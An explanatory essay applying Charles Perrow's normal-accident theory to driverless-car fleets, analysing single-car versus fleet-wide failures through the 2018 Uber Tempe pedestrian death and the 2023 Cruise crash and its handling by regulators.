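# Driverless Vehicle Fleets: Single-Car Accidents and Failures Across a Whole Fleet

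## Perrow's chart and how a driverless fleet is run

A robotaxi is a driverless car for hire. Companies in the United States and China run robotaxis in fleets. If one car crashes, the harm falls on the few people in or near it, as with any other car. But all the cars in a company's fleet use the same driving software, receive the same updates and depend on the same servers and remote staff, so one mistake at the company can affect every car. How bad a fleet's worst failure can be depends a good deal on whether the fleet is a large number of loosely connected cars or one tightly connected system spread over a city.

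The vocabulary for that question comes from Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale. In 1979 he was asked to write a position paper on Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where much of a reactor core had just melted. That work grew into a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984, extended in 1999). He argued that some systems will sooner or later have a serious accident, however hard everyone tries to prevent it, because of the way their parts connect. He called this a normal accident or system accident, in which several failures interact in a way that nobody expected. He wrote that "it is normal for us to die, but we only do it once"; "normal" here doesn't refer to how often such accidents happen.

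### Complexity and coupling

Perrow sorted systems along two dimensions. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not expect. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a later paper on his theory, adds that people either cannot see these interactions or cannot immediately understand them. One of Perrow's examples is a tanker that scraped a submerged wreck near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, spread along a shaft into the hot engine room, turned to gas and exploded. The cargo and the engines were linked only by being close together, not by design. The opposite of a complex interaction is a linear one, in which each step leads to the next in an order that anyone can follow.

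Coupling, the other dimension, is tight when a failure in one part quickly affects others, and loose when there is room to absorb it. Perrow's first test was whether a process can be delayed. A letter can sit in a sack overnight, but a chemical reaction continues while someone thinks. He also asked whether the steps can be reordered and whether there is more than one way to reach the goal. A loosely coupled system can waste some supplies, equipment and working hours without much harm. People in a loose system can also improvise replacements, while a tight one has only the buffers and spares its designers planned.

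The two dimensions form a chart with four quadrants. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow gave a dam as the linear and tightly coupled case, because people can easily understand how a failure unfolds but cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can fill in for an absent one and students can take many courses in a different order. The post office is linear and loosely coupled. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, the combination in which Perrow expected system accidents.

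Three Mile Island shows why. *Book Review*, an Ohio University course page on the book, describes the sequence. Pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped. Emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had left closed two days earlier blocked their flow. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, while a light on the control panel showed only that a signal to close it had been sent. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators then followed their training and reduced the flow of water into the core, which was the wrong response. Staff could easily have handled any one of the failures alone, and three of the four had happened before.

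Perrow's chart has entries for aircraft, airways, rail and marine transport, but none for cars. The entry "Single-goal agencies (Motor vehicles, post office)", in the linear and loose quadrant, refers to the government office that issues driving licences and registers vehicles. Anyone who wants to place a robotaxi fleet on the chart has to work from Perrow's definitions.

Systems can meet those definitions to different degrees. Perrow insisted that most interactions are linear in every system, including nuclear plants. According to the Ohio University page, perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear in an accident-prone system, compared with 99 percent in a safer one. Not everyone shares Perrow's view that some accidents are inevitable. A competing school, High Reliability Theory, stresses training, learning from experience and safety goals at all levels of an organisation. By Perrow's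 account, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found High Reliability Theory inadequate.

### What counts as the system

A fleet's place on the chart depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Perrow used four levels, which *Book Review* illustrates with a nuclear plant. A part is something like a valve, a unit is a collection of parts with one function, a subsystem is a group of units, and the system is the whole plant. Perrow called an event an incident if the disruption stays within a part or a unit, and an accident if it disrupts a subsystem or the whole system. US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and he reckoned 90 percent of these were incidents. That leaves about 300 accidents a year, of which he thought perhaps 5 or 10 percent, or about 15 to 30, were system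 accidents.

The same levels fit a robotaxi in two ways, shown in the two right-hand columns below. Perrow did not apply his scheme to robotaxis himself.

| Level | Nuclear plant | If the system is one car | If the system is the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | A valve | One camera | One car |
| Unit | A steam generator | All the cameras | The cars of one depot |
| Subsystem | Secondary cooling | All the sensors and the software that interprets them | Remote assistance |
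| System | The plant | The car | All the cars and the central services |

If a robotaxi hits and kills a pedestrian, Perrow's classification depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the car, the death is an accident, because the whole system has failed. If the system is a fleet of a thousand cars, the death is an incident, because one part has failed and the other 999 keep carrying passengers. These terms describe how far a failure spreads through a system, not its moral weight, though calling a death an incident sounds callous. Perrow classified victims separately, and the pedestrian is a third-party victim, like someone on the ground where an airliner crashes.

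The reverse case is equally hard to classify. A fault that stops every car in a city for an hour and injures nobody affects the fleet at its top level, but Perrow's definition of an accident also requires damage to people or objects.

Perrow also distinguished component failure accidents from system accidents. In a component failure accident, one or more failures follow a sequence that designers anticipated, while a system accident requires several failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated. The distinction does not depend on the size of the accident. A burst dam can drown thousands and still be a component failure accident, so a fault that disables a thousand cars is not necessarily a system accident.

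### Shared causes and concentration

Some components serve more than one subsystem. Perrow's standard example is a heat exchanger that takes waste heat from one process and feeds it to another. This saves fuel, but when the exchanger breaks, both processes fail together and the operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together. Perrow called this a common-mode failure. Engineers use the broader term common-cause failure when several units fail for the same reason, whether or not they fail at the same time.

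Perrow distrusted backups, the usual defence against failure. In *Normal Accidents* he relied on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who had argued that the components engineers kept adding to prevent common-mode failures created the complexity that caused them. A second computer in a car protects against a broken chip, but not against a mistake in the program if both computers run the same one.

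In his later work, Perrow turned from single plants to society as a whole. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), he blamed American vulnerability on concentrations of energy (dams, explosives, toxic stores), population, and economic and political power. A reviewer in American Scientist (2008) summed up his remedy as decentralising and diversifying in order to "shrink the targets", but objected that spreading people and plants out would only move the risk to other places or later times. The objection also has some force for cars. With ten small fleets, one bad update could affect fewer cars, but each company would have less driving experience to learn from and fewer staff to call on.

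Perrow's best evidence for decentralising comes from hospitals. *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, a draft essay (Perrow, 2008), describes the computer system of the US Veterans Administration, which thousands of its own doctors and nurses had helped to program. The system kept working after Hurricane Katrina, although the storm knocked out local sites. Congress then authorised money for a centralised system, and in August 2007 a single failure took down 17 medical facilities for a day. Perrow was arguing for decentralisation, and two episodes are too few to establish a general rule. Still, they compare similar work done with and without a common centre, which is close to the comparison that matters for robotaxis.

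In the published version of that essay, *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, however, Perrow (2011) considers why one fault had not brought down far more computer operating systems. About 90 percent of them came from Microsoft, which critics called a monoculture. His answer was that the operating system is only one layer. Above and around it sat millions of different combinations of virus protection, firewalls, servers and networks, and this variety kept failures isolated. He called it "an inescapable modularity", where a module is a part of a system whose insides depend heavily on one another but which is largely independent of the other modules.

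### How a robotaxi service works

Companies differ in the details, but the main pieces are much the same, and a single trip brings in most of them.

Before operating in a city, most companies send sensor cars down its streets and build a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, traffic lights and speed limits. Each robotaxi stores a copy of the map and compares it with what its sensors detect. When a passenger books a ride in an app, dispatch software on the company's servers chooses a car and sends it the pick-up point over the mobile network.

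The car's onboard computer does the driving. It reads the car's sensors many times a second, typically cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software uses these readings to work out what is around the car, predict how nearby people and vehicles will move, choose a path, and operate the steering and brakes. Engineers keep this loop inside the car because braking cannot wait for a phone signal. A car that loses its connection can therefore still steer and stop, though it may not be able to finish the trip.

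The software can't handle some scenes, such as a road worker waving traffic through on the wrong side or a street full of fire hoses. The car then typically slows or stops and asks remote assistance staff for help. They look at the camera images and answer a question or suggest an action, usually without steering the car. One person can serve many cars, which saves money as long as the cars need help at different times. If no answer comes, or if something on board breaks, the car makes a fallback stop, pulling over if it can and otherwise stopping where it is. Someone may have to fetch it.

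The cars send recordings back to the company. Engineers use them to change the software, then test the new version in simulation and on the road and distribute it wirelessly as an over-the-air update. They can release it to some cars before others. This staging is one of the few buffers that can keep an error made in the office from reaching every car, and like most buffers in a tightly coupled system, it has to be planned in advance.

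Perrow would have recognised a problem in relying on remote staff. He wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that tight coupling requires central decisions, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole, but that unexpected interactions require local decisions, because only the people on the spot can understand them. He knew of no clear solution short of a costly redesign. A robotaxi has no operator on the spot. The nearest equivalent is a person in an office looking at camera pictures, and Perrow lists indirect information among the features that make a system complex.

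### Four ways to fail for one reason

Cars that never touch one another can still fail for the same reason if they have a shared latent fault, a defect present in every car that shows only when a car meets the situation that triggers it. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), a paper on automation and nuclear weapons, recounts a well-known military case. In 2007, eight F-22 fighter jets lost their navigation, fuel subsystems and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. All eight had the same defect and met its trigger on the same flight, and no failure spread from jet to jet. Robotaxis will more often meet a trigger one at a time, on different streets and in different months, so their crashes will look unrelated until somebody compares them.

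Makers of ordinary cars already see this kind of failure in bad batches of airbags or brakes. Sharing a faulty airbag does not make a million family cars a tightly coupled system, so a shared latent fault alone is weak evidence of tight coupling.

A faulty update works differently, because it puts a new defect into cars that ran properly the day before. How many cars it reaches, and how fast, depends on whether the company stages the release. Even a sound update can do damage because of its timing. In the 2008 draft, Perrow described a two-day outage in August 2007 at Skype, the internet telephone service. By his account, so many customers downloaded the same Windows patches at the same time that Skype's system overloaded, exposing a fault in its own software that had lain dormant for four years. The patches, the schedule and the dormant fault were each harmless alone, so this outage does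 look like a system accident, though a small one.

Cars can also lose a central service, such as dispatch, remote assistance or the mobile network. This would affect every car that needs the service at that moment and would probably cause a simultaneous failure, with many cars out of action within the same minutes or hours. The effect depends largely on what the cars can still do alone. A car that can finish its trip and park has some slack, but a car that needs an answer before it can move has none.

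An outside event, such as a blizzard, flood, wildfire or coordinated attack by hackers, can affect many cars at once without any failure inside the company. Halloween can do the same, because costumes give pedestrians shapes that the software has rarely had to process. Perrow regarded the environment as a source of common-mode failure in even the most linear system, because it affects many parts at once. The four ways can also combine. If a storm confuses several hundred cars, each may send a reasonable request for help, and together the requests may overwhelm the staff. An average crash rate does not reveal this risk, because a shared cause can cluster failures without changing their average number. The formula for correlated failures captures this effect.

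### Where a fleet might go on the chart

In *Viewpoint*, an essay in an AI research journal, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) put artificial intelligence on Perrow's chart. They judged the AI of the time to be highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few products fed one model's output into another, and they expected future models to move towards the nuclear plant's quadrant. They also added two dimensions, availability and incompleteness. They added availability because almost anyone can obtain an AI model, unlike a reactor. By incompleteness they mean that AI systems work only up to a certain level of performance and do worse on inputs unlike their training data.

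One of their two case studies is a self-driving car combined with a language model that talks to the people in it. The language model would have to connect to the brakes, steering and accelerator, which would turn two complex systems into one tightly coupled system. They propose a confirmation screen, so that a person must approve an operation before the car carries it out. This is sensible for a private car. In a robotaxi, a remote worker may have to give the approval, which would loosen the coupling inside the car but make it more dependent on the company's centre.

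Bianchi and colleagues consider one car at a time, so they leave the fleet question open. They also use Perrow's term "normal accident" more loosely than he did. They write that Chernobyl unfolded much as he had outlined, but Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, denied that it was a normal accident. He reserved the term for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe and the system fails anyway, and he attributed Chernobyl to management.

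There are two opposing views of the fleet itself. The first is that a fleet is many loosely connected cars. Each has its own sensors, computer and brakes, and a collision on one street doesn't affect a car on another. A stopped car can wait, the company can send a different one, and the passenger can take a bus. Air traffic gives this view some support. When the New York control centre lost its telephone links in September 1991, pilots found working frequencies and diverted to other airports. The failure led to more than 400 cancelled flights, but no aircraft crashed. Perrow credited the loose coupling of air traffic, which tolerates delay and has alternative places to land. He drew a similar lesson from the date change in 2000, which caused many computer failures that stayed isolated.

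On the second answer, the whole fleet is one tightly connected system. A replacement car runs the same software as the car it replaces, so it does not help if the software is at fault. There are few remote staff, and the company running the fleet cannot bring in more at short notice. The variety that protected Microsoft's users is mostly absent, because the company has worked to make its cars alike. The fleet need not have much interactive complexity. If all its cars stop when one server stops, the failure would be easy to understand but hard to contain, which would put the fleet nearer to the dam than to the nuclear plant on Perrow's chart.

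The two sides can agree on nearly all the engineering and still disagree about the fallback stop. The stop is the ideal buffer for one car at the kerb, since the car waits and nothing else happens. But two hundred cars stopped across junctions hold up buses, ambulances and one another, and the crews sent to move them get stuck in the same traffic.

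## Tempe, 2018: one test car kills a pedestrian

On the evening of Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed in a crash involving a self-driving car. Investigators published far more about this crash than companies normally reveal about their software, so readers can trace the failures inside the car in steps of roughly a tenth of a second.

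The car was a test vehicle, not a robotaxi. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing the company's driving software, had fitted its system to a Volvo XC90 and put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame.

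### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was travelling at 44 mph in the right-hand lane, on a dry road with street lights. Herzberg was walking across the road from the median on the car's left. The nearest pedestrian crossing was 380 feet further on. Signs prohibited crossing where she was, although a decorative brick path on the median looked like a route for walkers.

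Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a presumed goal, which depended on the classification. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the presumed goal was to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, but it could predict their path from their past movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions.

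| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Nothing |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Nothing |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Nothing |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Nothing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane | Nothing |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Nothing |
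| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Detected an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently |

The sensors had no faults. The radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the impact. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. Even when a classification lasted long enough for a new prediction, the result was wrong, because the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the road, not across it. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The car slowed very slightly before the emergency, but only because it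 was due to turn right at the next junction.

The braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. The software defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When it detected one, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator that an emergency had begun. It travelled about 60 feet in that second.

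When the one-second delay ended, the software would brake up to its limits only if doing so could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, even if braking hard would have softened the impact. The software strictly limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. The brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and the car was 1.2 seconds from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency, so removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. Tempe police found that the car itself could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road.

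The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so these results may overstate how well the system would have worked. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably.

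### The operator and the company

The operator was the remaining safeguard, but her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg. She looked up about one second before the impact, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

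The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Research in aviation and industry has found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a human operator can become a weaker safeguard as the software improves.

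Uber had done little to counter this. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that simplified the recording, gave both jobs to one person, and ran more cars as a result. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people. The second person could also watch the road, and few drivers would watch television with a colleague beside them.

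Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. Even with so few checks, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. It therefore knew that some operators were using their phones, and it could have reviewed more recordings to find out how many. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

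The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no safety management experience, was also responsible for safety. The NTSB attributed the poor risk assessment and supervision to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed two contributing factors outside the company: Arizona had no process for approving tests with an operator on board, and Herzberg had crossed where she should not have, with enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgement.

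Only the operator was held criminally responsible. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The court had to judge her conduct that night, but only Uber could have made most of the changes that would have prevented the death.

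### Macrae's five kinds of risk

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Carl Macrae, a researcher at Nottingham University Business School, used the crash to develop a general account of how such systems fail. Macrae analysed 48 investigation documents, company reviews and press reports, and sorted the causes into five kinds of risk.

Structural risks come from how parts of a system depend on one another, and they are the closest to Perrow's theory. At Tempe, the misclassifications prevented a correct prediction, without which the car could not brake early, and the emergency rules then stopped it from braking late. Organisational risks come from how people arrange and supervise work, as with the lack of a safety manager and the unwatched recordings. Technological risks come from what the equipment can and cannot do, as with software that was still too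 immature for public roads.

Macrae's fourth kind of risk, epistemic, arises from how people build up knowledge and ignorance about a system. Uber's driving record seems a fair example. Its cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, and people might easily have taken that as evidence that the software could handle it. The fifth kind, cultural, arises from shared values, beliefs and habits. The NTSB's findings on safety culture belong mostly in this category.

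The categories overlap a good deal. Macrae lists the one-second delay as a structural risk because it let a small disruption grow, as an organisational risk because the operator got no warning of it, and as a technological risk because it made the car briefly ignore hazards. This overlap makes the framework a poor way to count causes, but it could be a useful checklist, since an investigator who looked only at the software might never ask about the missing warning. Macrae calls the framework provisional, which is reasonable because he derived it from a single crash.

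One of Macrae's structural findings applies to more than this car. Uber could put new software on public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests or meeting formal safety requirements. He concluded that weaknesses in software development were "tightly coupled to on-road vehicle behavior", a connection between the company and its cars.

### Was it a system accident?

Tempe certainly had the several failures that Perrow's definition requires, and they made one another worse. The changing classifications were so harmful because the software also discarded Herzberg's past positions. As a result, it recognized the emergency too late for gentle braking to help, and its rules did not allow hard braking. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking and relied on the operator, whom it barely supervised.

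The definition also requires that nobody could have anticipated the accident, which is harder to establish. The interaction inside the software was fairly obscure, though. A person walking beside a bicycle resembles more than one kind of object, so the software kept changing its classification, and each change deleted the evidence that would have shown where she was going. Plausibly, no engineer at Uber had pictured that sequence.

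Uber had anticipated the situation that led to the crash. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for pedestrians who cross the road outside marked crossings, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The software's designers had not allowed for them. Uber also expected the software to make mistakes, which was why the car had an operator. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the agency's report that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

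Landsberg already knew the outcome. Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns that people who study accidents tend to exaggerate what others should have foreseen. This warning applies somewhat to the obscure interaction in the software, but much less to the operators, because Uber had written the training course and disciplined people for using phones before Herzberg died.

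The Tempe crash was not a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense, because Uber was not trying hard enough to be safe. The car had the kind of structure he warned about, but the death looks more like a failure of management, as Chernobyl was in his account.

The coupling is easier to judge, because the system had so little time to recover. It first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and only 0.2 seconds remained once the suppression ended. Uber had in effect built a delay into the decision while the car kept moving. According to police calculations cited by Macrae, Herzberg would have been clear of the car if she had walked another 2.1 feet, which takes about half a second at a normal walking pace.

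### Why the crash did not spread

Uber kept 40 of these test cars in Tempe and also tested in Scottsdale, San Francisco, Pittsburgh and Toronto. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, confirms that the rest of Uber's 2017 Volvo XC90 fleet ran on the same system. Like the car that crashed, every one of them had a latent fault that would have made it discard a pedestrian's past positions and wait a second before braking.

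Only one car encountered the situation that triggered the error that night. The error arose in that car's computer, from its own sensors, and lasted less than six seconds. Nothing about it passed to the other cars. A second car could have killed someone in the same way only if it had come across a similar pedestrian while its operator was looking away. The car was therefore complex and tightly coupled internally but only loosely coupled to the rest of the fleet. This is the best evidence so far for treating a fleet as many separate cars.

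Loose coupling kept the cars from failing together, but it made none of them safer and helped to hide the fault. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with the software driving. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. Of the remaining two, one involved a bent bollard, and in the other the operator hit a parked car while swerving away from oncoming traffic. None of these incidents showed that the software could fail to recognise a woman with a bicycle for more than five seconds.

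The operators were less independent than they seem, because they had similar training and the same lax supervision. When Uber cut each car's crew from two people to one, it removed a safeguard from its whole operation, as a bad software update might have. The effect was still gradual, because 40 operators would not all be looking at their phones at once.

Although the crash involved only one car, Uber stopped testing all its cars on public roads on 19 March, the day after Herzberg's death, while it reviewed its procedures. A week later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend Uber's permission to test there. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May and laid off the operator. It resumed public testing on 20 December, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two people on board, and a new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a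 supervisor if the person in the driving seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber had also rewritten the faulty rules. The new software kept an object's past positions when the classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer waited before braking, and it braked hard even when that could only soften the impact. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other scenes, since the engineers already knew what this one contained. Still, when cars share software, a company that finds a fault can correct it in every car.

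Stopping the whole fleet was sensible because the cars that had not crashed had the same fault. After one car crashes, the company or its regulators can stop all the others, even if the cars have no technical connection on the road, as happened at Cruise in 2023. The stoppage did not affect Uber's passengers, because the company had stopped carrying them in its test cars the previous November. It also left no cars stranded in the street, since each had someone on board who could drive it back to the garage.

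## Cruise, October 2023: one crash takes a whole fleet off the road

In the autumn of 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, and it was expanding to other cities. Uber, by contrast, had only been testing its cars when it stopped them after the Tempe crash. On 2 October one of Cruise's cars ran over a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. By the end of the month Cruise had withdrawn all its driverless cars, and it never brought them back.

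Cruise had the law firm Quinn Emanuel examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent look for the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services. Neither firm was as independent as the NTSB. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview any regulators. Stanford CIS (2024), a university centre on internet law, complained that Exponent's analysis was heavily redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into one timeline. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

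### The crash at Fifth and Market

At 9:29 pm the Cruise car, with no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars moved off. A woman then stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

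| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman stepped onto the crossing |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She left the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking first |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The Cruise car's computer sent commands to brake and steer |
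| 0 | 18.6 mph | The Cruise car hit her |
| 0.23 | Slowing | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 mph | It began to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Slowing | It detected a problem with its wheels and began to stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stopped for good |

Cruise's managers insisted that the Nissan's driver, who fled, had caused the accident. That was true of the first collision, but Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have missed the woman if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane. Its software had been tracking her for more than half a minute and began to lose her within a second of the Nissan's impact. The car finally braked in response to an unidentified object in the road.

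Koopman also criticises what the car did earlier. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing. Almost two seconds before the woman and the Nissan collided, the software had also predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other.

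### Why the car moved again

Cruise had programmed its cars to stay where they were after a serious frontal impact and to pull over after a lesser one at the side. The software located the impact using tracking data from the moment before. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side. An error in its map also contributed to the decision to move. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then set off towards the kerb.

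A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. About two seconds into the manoeuvre, the left front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The car eventually stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a problem with the car. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

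Pulling over is one kind of fallback stop. Companies use it because another driver may hit a car stopped in a traffic lane. Stopped cars can also block emergency crews. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis in San Francisco that did so after stopping to avoid a crash. The city's fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work in various ways. Cruise had also been criticized for groups of cars that stopped and blocked streets. Koopman suspects that such criticism encouraged the company to make its cars clear the lane quickly.

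Perrow's view that safety devices can themselves cause accidents fits the Cruise crash fairly well. The pullover made a bad injury worse through an obscure interaction between the lidar's blind area, the lost track, the map and the collision rules.

Nothing in the Cruise car had broken, whereas at Three Mile Island a safety device, a relief valve, had stuck open. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and the pullover worked as its designers intended once the software had misjudged the collision. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262, an international vehicle safety standard, defines hazards in terms of malfunctions. It implicitly assumes that a system is safe if it carries out its design perfectly. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because the design itself falls short, which better describes what happened here.

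The Cruise car also moved after the collision before anyone could check the software's assessment. Uber's software in Tempe had made the opposite error, waiting a second when it should have braked. Koopman recommends a short pause after any detected collision so that remote assistance can look before the car moves. This would make the car depend more on the company's centre, but collisions are rare enough that the extra calls should be manageable on an ordinary day.

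The crash was closer to a system accident than Tempe was. Some Cruise employees thought it unrealistic to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and one phrase used inside the company was "insane hypothetical". That supports the idea that nobody had anticipated the sequence. Still, it is plausible that a person could be trapped under a car after a collision, and a designer could have planned for that without imagining how it would happen. Koopman also argues that Cruise had removed safety drivers from its cars too early. A driver on board could have prevented the dragging by keeping the car still.

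### What the remote staff knew

The car connected to remote assistance within five seconds of the impact. The operators were contractors in Arizona, about 700 to 800 miles away. The car was already pulling over when its pictures and sound reached them, so they had at most a few seconds to intervene. According to Cruise's notes from interviews about a week later, one operator had seen the woman thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another had seen the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview either operator, so the notes are the only evidence of what they saw.

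If the notes are right, people working for Cruise saw or heard much of the accident as it happened, but its managers didn't learn of the dragging for hours. Remote assistance described the event as a minor collision, and Cruise's incident team graded it accordingly. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did. Emergency crews arrived eight minutes after the crash and used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it still.

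A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood along the car's path. At about 11:30 pm Cruise raised the accident to its most serious grade and paged up to 200 more employees. At 3:45 am, more than six hours after the accident, a director in San Francisco's online "war room" who had been studying data from the Arizona centre told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. Perrow worried that people at the centre of a system would not understand events at its edge. At Cruise, one office had received the information within seconds, but it did not reach the others.

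### How one crash reached every car

On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick repair. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. They thought the evidence was too weak to outweigh the fleet's overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event. The cars kept carrying passengers for another three weeks.

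Cruise had spent that day briefing officials. More than 100 employees had already heard about the dragging, and in one preparatory meeting a company lawyer called it the biggest issue. But the staff planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. They met the mayor's office, the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The staff said the presenter's internet connection faltered in all three meetings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Only the city's transport, police and fire officials, who saw the video uninterrupted, asked about it.

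NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the agency. The DMV maintained that Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop, and the DMV did not get its own copy of the full video until 13 October. Cruise's press team told reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, and kept saying this after senior members of the team knew it was wrong.

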